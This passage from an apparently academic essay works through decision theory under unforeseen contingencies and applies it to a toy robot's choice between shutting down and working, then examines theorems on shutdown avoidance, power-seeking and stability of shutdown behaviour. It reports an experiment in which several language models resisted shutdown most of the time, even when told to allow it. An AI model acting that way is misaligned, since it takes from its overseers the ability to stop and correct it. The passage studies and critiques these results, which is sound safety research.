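where the maximum is over the options *b* on menu *x*, and the sum is over a set of states *s*. Each state is a set of tastes she might turn out to have, and U(*b*, *s*) is how good option *b* would then be. She picks a menu, finds out her tastes, and orders the best dish available.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 3 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 4 |

With these numbers, a menu with only fish is worth 3 + 0 = 3 and one with only steak is worth 1 + 4 = 5. The menu with both is worth 3 + 4 = 7, so the diner prefers to keep both dishes available.

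The diner doesn't have to know why her tastes might change. Fish may appeal to her because of a heat wave, a new diet, or something that has never crossed her mind. *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kreps, 1992) therefore reinterprets the formula as a model of people who know they can't foresee everything. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) explains the idea with contracts that give a menu of permitted actions for each circumstance a person can describe. If the person still wants several actions to choose from after describing a circumstance as fully as she can, she must expect to learn something her description leaves out.

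### Working out the states from choices

The states in Kreps's formula are not unique. Suppose an agent prefers longer menus of jobs to shorter ones and doesn't care which jobs are on them. The table gives two explanations for this preference, with the value of each job in states 1, 2 and 3.

| Job | One favorite per state | A strict ranking in every state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
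| B | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three jobs are worth 4, 5 and 6 if the agent has one favorite per state, and 3, 5 and 6 if it has a strict ranking. Longer menus are worth more in both cases, so we can't tell from the agent's choices among menus which explanation is right.

This example comes from *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001), which solves the problem by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu offers job A and a coin toss between jobs B and C, and the agent can add a coin toss between jobs A and B. If the agent has one favorite job per state, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition. If it instead has a strict ranking of the jobs, the new coin toss is the best item in state 2, where it is worth 1.5 and the other items are worth 1. The addition then raises the menu's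 value from 4.5 to 5, so the agent would pay for it.

If the agent judges lotteries in every state by their expected utility, essentially only one set of possible tastes fits its choices. Dekel and colleagues call this set the subjective state space. The other main condition is that the agent gains nothing from being allowed to pick at random from its menu. The size of the subjective state space measures how uncertain the agent is about its future tastes.

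The agent's choices still don't reveal how likely it considers each state, because doubling a state's probability and halving every utility in it leaves the value of every menu unchanged.

### Did the agent foresee it after all?

Kreps's formula is meant to describe an agent that can't list what might happen, yet the agent acts as if it had a complete list of how it might come to feel about its options. Dekel and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach, which replaces unforeseen events with foreseen payoffs. They leave open whether the agent has such a list in mind or only behaves as if it did.

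Dekel and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Maskin and Tirole that if the parties to a contract know all the possible payoffs, it makes no difference that nobody can describe the events behind them. In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues also note that nobody had found a thought experiment in which unforeseen events clearly lead people to choices that models of this kind can't explain. Daniel Ellsberg had found one for unknown probabilities in 1961, and it led economists to develop new theories.

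The objection implies that menu choices reveal only the changes of taste that a person allows for, and her tastes may change in other ways. A diner who sees no use for a vegetarian dish today may want one on the night of the meal.

The survey suggests a way to find out what an agent has overlooked. If someone has never thought of an event, telling her that it might or might not happen can change her decision, even though the statement contains no information. An evaluator could tell the robot that there might or might not be a job D. If the robot then gave up more than before to keep the workshop open, its earlier choices had not fully allowed for job D.

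### The robot's menu

If the robot shuts down now, it commits itself to a menu containing only shutdown. If it waits and can still shut down later, its menu contains shutdown and jobs A, B and C. By Kreps's second assumption, waiting is at least as good, and it is better if there is any state in which the robot would prefer a job. The robot doesn't need to know what might cause that state. Tarsney's argument about a robot that could still shut down from inside the workshop has the same structure.

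This reasoning requires that waiting is free and that shutdown remains available, as it did when the robot could look behind the unmarked door before choosing. If waiting reduces the payoff, the robot must compare that loss with the gain from choosing later. Suppose shutdown is worth 5 and work is equally likely to be worth 4 or 5.5. A robot that can wait to learn what work is worth before choosing expects (5 + 5.5)/2 = 5.25, compared with 5 from shutting down now, so it should wait if the loss from waiting is less than 0.25.

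The robot must also trust its own later choices. Dekel and colleagues drop the assumption that a longer menu is never worse, since people sometimes want to protect themselves from temptation. The additive version of their formula subtracts the values from states in which commitment is valuable. Suppose shutdown is worth 5 and work 7 in an ordinary state, while shutdown is worth 0 and work 3 in a state of temptation, whose value is subtracted. The menu with shutdown alone is worth 5 − 0 = 5, and the menu with both is worth 7 − 3 = 4, so this robot shuts down immediately even though waiting carries no penalty.

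### How beliefs make room for a new event

Ordinary Bayesian updating shifts probability among a list of possibilities as evidence arrives, but it can't add to the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a continent he had never heard of.

They define a state by the consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number from four to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it from four to eight, because each old state splits in two.

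The main assumption is that discovering new states does not change the agent's preference between two bets that differ only in the old states and pay the same in all the new ones. The agent's attitude to known risks must also stay the same. Karni and Vierø prove that an expected-utility maximizer who meets these conditions keeps the same relative likelihoods for all the old states.

Suppose an agent gives two events probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It then learns of a third event and gives it a probability of 0.2. The old events share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportion as before, so their probabilities become 0.48 and 0.32. If the agent later rules out the new event, ordinary Bayesian updating restores 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism".

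The rule also covers events that the agent had considered impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama placed the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but saw no connection between them. Learning of such a connection raises the probability of a state from zero to a positive number, which ordinary updating can't do.

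How much probability the new event should get is left open. Karni and Vierø respond that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, goes further for an agent that samples one object after another. If it has made *T* observations and found *K* different kinds of object, one of the rules he studies is

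chance of a new kind = (α*K* + θ)/(*T* + θ).

Schipper shows how to infer the numbers α and θ from the agent's choices. If α is zero, the rule is the Chinese restaurant process, and the chance of a new kind doesn't depend on how many kinds the agent has found so far. If α is positive, that chance is higher when the agent has found more kinds in the same number of observations. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the chance of a new kind after nine observations is 25% if they included three kinds and 40% if they included six. Agents that follow this rule also satisfy reverse Bayesianism.

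### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, objects to reverse Bayesianism with two examples. In one, a guest is staying in a flat that a tenant called Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks the landlord and Bob are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. Both probabilities should then fall but stay equal.

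The other example is a fair coin. Someone believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then learns that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. The probability of heads should stay at one half, and only the probability of a lion should fall.

Suppose the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2 in both cases.

| Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
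| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

In both cases, something that could happen in one known way turns out to have another, so a rule that uses only the old probabilities can't give the right answer in both. Reverse Bayesianism breaks down when it is applied to every old event at once. "The singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" were equally likely before, so they would have to stay equally likely, which leaves no probability that the singer is another tenant. Mahtani concludes that the right answer depends on attitudes the person already had unconsciously, such as how surprised the guest would be to meet another tenant.

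Bradley, who had defended a general form of the rule, accepts the objection in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022). He replies that the agent must decide what each old possibility corresponds to in the new set before applying the rule. In the flat example, "Bob" still means Bob, and the other tenant is an added possibility. In the coin example, "tails" still means tails, but it splits into two designs. Bradley also rejects Mahtani's appeal to unconscious attitudes. A person who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to bet at even odds that quetzals can fly, but that disposition would not justify believing it.

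Bradley's reply removes the contradiction, but the agent now needs a way to decide what corresponds to what. Bradley acknowledges that the theory still lacks a full account of this. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, treats this decision as a separate stage. On his account, the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set.

The robot faces the same question about shutdown. Suppose it knows of two orders it might receive tonight, "shut down" and "do job A", and considers them equally likely. It then learns about job B and gives it a probability of 0.2. The chance of shutdown falls to 0.4 if its owners pick from a single list of orders, but stays at 0.5 if they first decide whether they need the robot at all. Thorstad's Dreamland raised a similar problem for counting, because the result depended on whether different ways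 of being off counted as separate outcomes.

### The cobra bounty

*Unintended Consequences*, by Vierø, Evan Piermont and Joseph Halpern, a co-creator of the MDPU, describes an agent that acts on a wrong model of the world and may or may not discover the error. The agent's beliefs are probabilities over causal models, which are sets of equations for how some variables depend on others. An action sets some variables and lets the agent observe others. The agent is in a steady state, and keeps taking the same action, if that action is the best one given its beliefs and the resulting observations leave those beliefs unchanged.

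The main example is a story in which a governor in British colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. In the governor's model, the bounty makes people hunt, and hunting reduces the snake population from 1 to 0. Each unit of snakes lowers his utility by 2, and paying the bounty lowers it by 1. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he offers it.

The governor hasn't considered that people might breed cobras to collect the bounty. Breeding adds 2 to the snake population, so the actual utility is −2 × 2 − 1 = −5, which is impossible in his model. The theory therefore includes fallback beliefs, which specify what an agent believes after seeing something it had ruled out. The governor switches to a model with breeding and withdraws the bounty. Utility returns to −2, as his new model predicts, and he has reached a steady state.

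The governor discovers his mistake only because his wrong model makes the bounty look attractive. If the bounty had cost 3 instead of 1, he would have expected −3 from it and never offered it. He would then have been in a steady state from the start and never learned about breeding. The paper's own example of a lasting error is a tribe that performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. Because the tribe never skips it, every sunrise confirms their belief.

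If nothing in the environment is random and the agent's fallback beliefs do not rule out the true model, its behavior always reaches a steady state. With randomness, its behavior may never settle. Suppose an agent is sure that one of two levers works 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both work half the time. Whichever lever it uses eventually looks like the worse one, so it switches between them forever.

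### The price of a surprise

The governor was certain that his model was right. *Unintended Consequences* also describes an agent that suspects its models are incomplete but can't tell what is missing. For each action, this agent has a believed chance *x* of seeing something that none of its models can explain. It also has a guess, *v*\*, at how much such a surprise would be worth in total, including everything that follows from it. The value of the action is

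*x* × *v*\* + (1 − *x*) × (known value).

The explore action in an MDPU leads to something that the analyst, at least, can describe. Here *v*\* is a single number for all possible surprises, good and bad, and the agent can't break it down.

Suppose shutdown is worth 5 to the robot and carries no chance of a surprise. Work has a 0.1 chance of a surprise, which the robot values at *v*\*, and is worth 4 otherwise. The expected value of work is then 0.1 × *v*\* + 3.6, so the robot keeps working only if *v*\* exceeds 14. If the chance of a surprise is *x*, the threshold is 4 + 1/*x*.

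| Chance of a surprise at work | *v*\* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 104 |
| 0.05 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 |

These thresholds are for a single decision. If the robot can choose again after every uneventful step, each step at work brings another chance of a surprise, and a smaller *v*\* is enough. Suppose work pays 0.4 per step and the robot discounts by 0.9, so that work without surprises is still worth 4 in total. If the chance of a surprise is 0.1 at every step, the value *V* of working on satisfies

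*V* = 0.1 × *v*\* + 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.9 × *V*).

*V* exceeds 5 if *v*\* is above 5.9. A robot that guesses 10 would therefore shut down if it had to decide once and for all, but keep working if it could reconsider at each step.

The agent can also revise the chance of a surprise as it gains experience. If the robot guesses 10 and halves the chance after each uneventful step, it works for three steps and then shuts down. The paper's extended definition of a steady state also requires that the believed chance of a surprise has stopped changing. A robot that never lowers this chance can keep working forever, like the MDPU robot that was certain of job D.

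### What could determine *v*\*

The model places no restriction on *v*\*, so it can be negative. Suppose work is worth 6, shutdown is still worth 5, and the chance of a surprise at work is again 0.1. If the robot must decide once and for all, it shuts down when *v*\* is below −4, even though work is the better of the two options it understands. A pessimistic value for the unknown can therefore lead to shutdown, just as an optimistic one can lead to continued work.

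Earlier economic models don't settle the question either. Dekel and colleagues discuss an investment in Haiti that normally pays 10 but pays −100 if there is a revolution, a possibility the investor has never considered. One proposal is that the investor implicitly assumes there will be no revolution and values the investment at 10. Another treats the result as an unexplained range from −100 to 10 and takes a weighted average of the two ends, with more weight on the worse end if the investor is more pessimistic. With equal weights, the investment is worth −45.

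The robot's situation can set a lower limit on *v*\*. If the robot can examine a surprise and still shut down without loss, a surprise should be worth at least 5, the value of shutting down. Work that is otherwise worth 6 is then worth at least 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9, so the possibility of a surprise no longer leads the robot to shut down. For work that is otherwise worth 4, the limit is only 4.1, which is not enough to keep the robot working. The lower limit on *v*\* would not apply to a surprise that destroys the robot or disables its off switch, because the robot could no longer shut down without loss.

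De Blanc's averaging would cap *v*\* at 5 if shutdown is the best old state. Work that is otherwise worth 4 could then never be worth more than shutdown, however likely a surprise was.

An evaluator could at least measure the robot's guess. Karni and Vierø (2016) give conditions under which an agent's choices reflect both a belief about the chance of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for consequences it can't describe, which may not exist. Two measurements would be enough if the robot decides once and for all. Suppose the evaluator varies the value of shutdown and finds that the robot is indifferent between shutdown and work when shutdown is worth 5 and work has a known value of 4, and again when shutdown is worth 6.8 and work has a known value of 6. Raising the known value by 2 raised the point of indifference by 1.8, so the robot gives known outcomes a weight of 0.9 and surprises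 a weight of 0.1, which makes *v*\* 14. This assumes that changing the known value of work doesn't affect what the robot expects from a surprise.

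## The Krakovna-Kramár theorem: a shutdown choice outside the training data

Measuring what a robot expects from surprises requires offering it choices, but designers often need a prediction earlier, when all they have is a record of its behavior in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, most of the goals that fit an agent's training lead it to avoid shutdown in a situation it has never met. Their theorem counts only the reward functions consistent with training, whereas the 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues also included many that training would rule out.

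### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramár divide the states of an MDP into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. A reward function is training-compatible if the trained agent takes the best action under that function in every visited state. They assume that the trained agent's goal is one of these functions, though not necessarily the one its designers used.

The video game CoinRun shows how far compatible goals can differ. The player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) always put the coin at the right end during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" therefore required the same moves, and the agent's training fit both goals. When the experimenters put the coin in random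 places, the agent still ran competently to the right end and generally ignored the coin. Levels with the coin elsewhere were unvisited states, and the training rewards did not determine their value.

Suppose the robot's designers trained it to stack boxes in a warehouse, and it has never seen the workshop and has never shut down. One goal gives a high reward for job A, and another gives a high reward for shutdown. Both are compatible with the robot's training because a robot with either goal stacks boxes perfectly.

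### The proof, step by step

The proof relies on recurrent states, which are states that some policy is certain to return to. Jobs A, B and C are recurrent because the robot stays in them. Shutdown is not recurrent, and it gives its reward only once, whereas in the opening version of the example it gave a reward at every step, as the jobs did.

The robot reaches shutdown one step after its choice, and a job two steps after it, because the workshop entrance lies in between. Suppose the entrance pays nothing and the robot discounts rewards by γ per step. Measured against a single shutdown payment, a job's reward then counts

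*V* = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

times. *V* is 9 if γ is 0.9, and it is above 1 whenever γ is above 1/2. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any compatible goal that makes shutdown the best choice. Shutdown's single reward must exceed *V* times job A's reward, so it is the larger of the two.
2. Swap the two rewards. Job A now pays the larger amount *V* times over and shutdown pays the smaller amount once, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.
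3. The new goal still fits the training, because the robot visited neither state there.
4. Swaps with job B or job C work in the same way. Two different swaps never produce the same goal, because the job that received shutdown's reward is always the best-paid one afterwards.

The last step, from swaps to a share, uses Turner and Tadepalli's *n*-to-1 result. This result applies to retargetable decision procedures, meaning that permuting the inputs (here, the rewards) can move the choice from one set of outcomes to another. Steps 2 and 4 provide the permutations, and step 3 shows that the permuted rewards are still allowed inputs (here, compatible goals).

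If *V* is above 1 for *n* recurrent states, the compatible goals that avoid shutdown therefore outnumber those that favor it by at least *n* to 1. Ignoring ties, the share of compatible goals that avoid shutdown is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 3 in 4 for the robot. A higher discount factor can raise *n*, because *V* can then exceed 1 even for states that the agent can revisit only rarely.

### Paying once makes a difference

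The 3 in 4 here is a lower limit, whereas the same figure in the opening count was the exact share. The table shows how many of the 24 ways of assigning four rewards lead the robot to keep going. The right-hand column uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Rewards for the four end states | Shutdown pays at every step | Shutdown pays once |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18 | 24 |
| 1, 2, 3, 40 | 18 | 18 |
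| −4, −3, −2, −1 | 18 | 0 |

In the first row, even a shutdown reward of 4 is worth less than a job reward of 3 counted nine times. The share falls to the theorem's limit only when one reward is more than nine times the next, as in the second row. If all four rewards come independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1, the robot shuts down in about 1 case in 2,900. That figure is so low mainly because the shutdown reward is counted only once. If the robot received it at every step, a very patient robot would shut down in 1 case in 4.

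Giving the shutdown reward only once also weakens the storage-bay objection to the opening count. If each of the five ways of being off gives its reward just once and the rewards range from 1 to 8, continuing is best in every assignment of rewards, rather than in 3 out of every 8.

The third row shows why Krakovna and Kramár assume that no reward is negative. Its rewards are those in the first row minus 5. This changes nothing in the warehouse, and each goal still ranks the four end states in the same order. But the robot now gets a negative reward at every step of any job and only once for shutting down, so it always shuts down. The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that learned goals treat continued existence as at least as good as nothing, and training in the warehouse gives no reason to think they do.

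### What novelty supports and what it strains

The table lists the assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar state, and how well each fits a robot that meets something new.

| Assumption | In an open world |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal, modeled as a reward for every state | Strained, because the agent may have no idea that some states exist |
| Every compatible goal is equally likely | Plausible only if the new states resemble nothing in training |
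| The states and actions are finite in number | Strained if the list has no end |
| No reward is negative | Unaffected |
| The discount factor is high | Unaffected |
| The agent can't get from the new state back to a training state | Supported if the change is permanent, but not if the robot can walk back out |

The last assumption ensures that the recurrent states in the proof are all unvisited, so their rewards can be swapped. It is probably stronger than necessary, since a robot that could return to rewarding work in the warehouse would have one more reason not to shut down.

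Step 3 also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states from its training states, a condition the list omits. Suppose a corridor led from the warehouse to the choice between shutdown and the workshop, and the robot never took it. Under one goal, stacking boxes gives a reward of 5 per step, shutdown gives 40 once and the jobs give almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the warehouse is worth 50 and leaving to shut down is worth 36, so the goal fits the robot's behavior. After a swap, job A gives 40 per step and leaving is worth 324. A robot with the swapped goal would have left, so that goal does not fit the training. CoinRun avoids this problem because a player can't walk from a training level into a test level. Novelty helps too, because a robot could not have reached a workshop that opened only after its training.

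Novelty also undermines the theorem, because the theorem requires the agent to choose well in the new state. The agent must know which action shuts it down and where the others lead. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a standard deep Q-network playing the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. It explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change of reward can send it to another one. Similarly, swapping rewards can't send the robot to job A if it doesn't recognize the workshop door. The theorem thus concerns a situation in which the agent knows what its actions do but hasn't encountered the rewards before.

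The states are new only to the agent. The analyst has listed them all and given each a value under every possible goal. De Blanc's agent could not do this, because its goal assigned no values to the states of its new model. If the robot translated its goal by de Blanc's averaging, the warehouse values would determine the values of the workshop jobs, and nobody could swap them freely.

An incomplete list affects this count less than the opening one, at least in one direction. If the analyst has overlooked job D, the true limit is 4 in 5, so "at least 3 in 4" is still correct. But this count is also impossible if the list of jobs is endless.

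### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

Critics attack the even draw more than any other assumption, and the experiments on CoinRun and similar games are evidence against it. If every reward function over the new levels were equally likely, most trained agents would pursue some arbitrary spot rather than the coin or the right end, and separate training runs would produce different goals. Langosco and colleagues instead found consistent behavior when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

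In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. A goal based on color and one based on shape fit its training equally well, but it chose the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are easier to represent or that provide more frequent rewards.

Small changes in training also affect how the agent behaves in levels it never saw. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere, even though many goals that ignored coins further left were also compatible with its training. The learning algorithm also matters. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of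 test levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.5%. An agent with a different algorithm pursued the coin correctly, although it could also learn from the test levels without seeing their rewards.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad makes the general objection with the example of an unattended albino snake. A person who has never encountered one still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about theft from other cases. If they instead chose at random, with equal odds for each option, the chance of walking away would be at most one half, and would fall with each additional bad option, such as using the snake to scare children. Thorstad argues that current AI systems, like people, learn general concepts and could infer from similar cases that they should honor a request to shut down.

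Tests on language models give this objection some support. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models were told, partway through a set of math problems, that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. If the choice were an even draw, the models would often avoid shutdown whatever the prompt said. But these models had been trained extensively to follow instructions, so a clearly worded request may not have been outside their training in the theorem's sense.

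The best reply is that the conclusion can hold even if the goals aren't equally likely. In the case where 18 of 24 goals avoid shutdown, training would have to make each of the other six goals three times as likely as each of the 18 for a 50% chance of shutdown, and 27 times as likely for a 90% chance. A bias toward simple goals, or toward goals that resemble the training reward, doesn't obviously favor shutdown. Something in the training has to favor it, and Thorstad agrees that ample experience with shutdown requests would improve safety.

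This reply gets stronger as the new situation gets more unusual. An albino snake is easy to recognize as a snake and as someone's property, but a robot that has only stacked boxes has no similar case to help it infer how it should treat an off switch. The theorem is therefore more credible for narrowly trained agents than for language models trained on a lot of text about shutdown.

Some critics doubt that training produces a goal of this kind. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says the theorem replaces one idealization, an agent that is optimal for a given reward, with another, an agent with a training-compatible goal. It leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It also notes that Turner, the lead author of the 2021 theorem, has argued that trained policies do not optimize reward.

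### From avoiding shutdown to seeking power

Even if the theorem holds for a trained agent, it shows only that the agent declines an action that would switch it off. Nobody in the model tries to stop the agent, and it doesn't have to harm anyone to keep running. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, includes the theorem among results that establish a tendency to avoid shutdown or keep options open, but not a tendency to seek power.

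In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad says an argument for existential risk would have to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue certain values to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Showing that something is useful for a goal does not establish the claim, because agents have several goals and weigh them against one another. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it, since he also cares about other people and the law.

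The theorem's count leaves out any damage the robot must cause to avoid shutdown. In the robot example, suppose shutdown gives a one-time reward of 4, the best job gives 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Continuing is then worth 9, which is 5 more than shutting down. If the robot could stay on only by causing damage that its goal counts as a loss of 6, it would shut down. The theorem also bans negative rewards, which excludes states that a goal ranks as worse than nothing.

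One reply is that a more patient agent will accept a larger loss to avoid shutdown. At a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would accept a one-time loss of up to 95 to stay on, and at 0.999 a loss of up to 995. For a very patient agent, a slight preference for working can outweigh almost any single harm. But this holds only if the goal counts the harm once. If the harm counts as a loss of 2 at every step of the job, the robot shuts down however patient it is. How much harm the agent would accept to stay on therefore depends on the content of its goal, as Thorstad maintains.

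A better reply is that the theorem supports a different part of the case for risk. People who doubt that AI could be catastrophic often say that we could switch off a misbehaving system. If most goals compatible with its training favor staying on, they can't take that for granted, whatever caused the misbehavior. Thorstad himself places shutdown avoidance at this later point in the argument. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he also acknowledges that Krakovna and Kramár claim neither that such situations are common nor that they would lead to catastrophe. He answers there that an urgent, well-explained request to shut down gives an agent evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares at all about such harm has a reason to comply. The theorem leaves out this reason because its agent receives no request.

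### When power is a convergent goal

Tarsney asks when an agent with unknown goals would choose the more powerful of two options, which is a broader question than whether it avoids shutdown. He measures an option's power by the lotteries it makes available, meaning the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about. He assumes that all permutations of the agent's utilities are equally likely, that no assignment of utilities is impossible, and that the agent is almost certain to care about some differences between outcomes. The table gives his results for four ways one option can offer more than another.

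| The more powerful option offers | Chance that the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Above 50% |
| All of those, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction | 100% |
| Every lottery the other offers once the outcomes are relabeled, and more | At least 50% |
| All of those after relabeling, with room to shift each one in any direction | Above 50% |

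The robot's choice fits the third row because, if we relabel shutdown as job A, the workshop offers that job along with B and C. The choice doesn't fit the fourth row, because a robot in the workshop can't give shutdown even a small probability. Tarsney's general result therefore guarantees only a 50% chance that the robot enters the workshop, while symmetry among the four outcomes gives 75% if there are no ties. If the robot could still shut down from inside the workshop, its choice would fit the first row, and it would enter in 7 of 8 cases, assuming it tosses a coin when its favorite outcome is shutdown, which both options allow.

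Most real choices fit none of the rows, because each option lacks something the other offers. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. Suppose two employment agencies would each assign the robot to shutdown or to job A, B or C. The first lets the robot rule out one outcome, then picks one of the other three at random. The second lets it name a favorite, which it gets with probability 1/2, while each of the other outcomes has probability 1/6.

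If the robot values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, the first agency is worth 1 and the second 5/6. If it values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, the first agency is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. A robot that values most outcomes highly gains more from the power to avoid the worst one, while a robot that values few outcomes highly gains more from the power to promote the best one. Without knowing which kind of goal is more common, an analyst can't predict the choice.

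Tarsney himself gives the best reply to this limitation. For every expected-utility maximizer, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The ranking can therefore predict the behavior of an agent that has a good chance of gaining such power, unless the attempt requires large sacrifices or the agent already expects to do very well without it. The ranking is much less useful for predicting what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't control everything and trying to do so is risky.

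This reply still needs a complete list of outcomes. A robot that can bring about shutdown or any of jobs A, B and C with certainty has absolute power over the outcomes it knows. If the analyst also knows of job D, which the robot can't bring about, the robot lacks absolute power over the analyst's list. By its own measure, the robot would gain nothing by seeking more power, but the analyst would still expect it to have a reason to do so.

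## Stability of shutdown behavior when the environment changes slightly

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns a situation whose rewards were left undetermined by the agent's training, but many changes are much smaller than that. For example, a robot that reliably switches itself off in a test hall may next work in a building with one more workbench, and its owners will want to know whether it still does so there. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove that it does under either of two sets of conditions. They also construct a case in which an arbitrarily small change makes the agent never shut down.

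### A distance between states

De Blanc's method for translating utilities borrowed from bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent only if every action earns exactly the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with exactly the same probabilities. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) object that probabilities in real models are estimates. If an action leads to a state with a small reward 50% of the time from one state and 50.1% of the time from another, the two states don't count as equivalent, although an agent could treat them alike and lose almost no reward.

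Ferns and colleagues replaced the test with a distance, the bisimulation metric. With a discount factor γ, a common version is

d(*s*, *t*) = the maximum over all actions of (1 − γ) × (difference in reward) + γ × W.

W measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one action's distribution over next states into the other's. Ferns and colleagues explain it as a transport problem, in which each move between two states contributes the amount of probability moved times the distance between them. Since W depends on d, the definition refers to itself. A computer can solve it by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

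*Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) extended this to states in different environments. It matches each state in either environment with the closest state in the other, and defines the distance between the environments as the largest distance between matched states.

Gunter and colleagues' first theorem requires good policies to shut down from every state, so it doesn't apply to the robot example as it stands, because a robot that has settled permanently in job A never shuts down. Suppose instead that the robot can choose to work or switch off at any time, both at the workshop entrance and in job A. The reward is 0 at the entrance, 0.5 per step in job A, and 1 per step after shutdown, and γ is 0.9.

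The owners then replace job A with two workbenches. Bench 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and bench 2 gives 0.52, and a robot that enters the workshop is equally likely to get either one.

- Bench 1 works exactly like job A, so the distance between them is 0.
- The distance *d* between bench 2 and job A satisfies *d* = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × *d*, so it is 0.02.
- The new entrance is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.009 from the old one.

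Shutdown stays the same. The two environments are 0.02 apart, which is the distance at bench 2, the worst-matched state, even though one environment has three states and the other has four. In the opening count, by contrast, splitting shutdown into storage bays changed the result.

### When every good policy shuts down

A policy is within ε of optimal if it loses less than ε in expected discounted reward from any starting state. Suppose that in the old environment, every such policy shuts down after at most *N* steps on average, wherever it starts. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is then a distance δ such that, if a new environment is less than δ away and no other state in it is within √δ of the shutdown state, every policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment shuts down after at most *N* + 1 steps on average.

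In the robot's old workshop, the best policy is to switch off immediately. The robot loses 0.45 for each extra step in job A, so a policy that loses less than 1 in total can have up to a 0.74 probability of staying in job A at each step. With such a policy, the robot takes at most 3.9 steps on average to shut down, so *N* is 4 when ε is 1. If the workshop with two benches is close enough, the theorem guarantees shutdown within 5 steps for policies that lose less than 0.5. A direct calculation gives about 2.3 steps.

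The proof sorts the new states into groups, one for each old state. It sets δ below half the smallest distance between non-equivalent old states, so no new state can belong to two groups. Both benches belong to job A's group. The probabilities of moving between groups are then almost the same as before, and so is the average time to shutdown.

This also limits the theorem. The entrance and job A are only 0.05 apart, so δ has to be below 0.025 in this example, and other steps of the proof may require it to be even smaller. If the old model has many similar but not identical states, the theorem covers only tiny changes. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful.

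The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the reward function and that the agent is nearly optimal for it. It does not cover an agent that has learned a different training-compatible goal.

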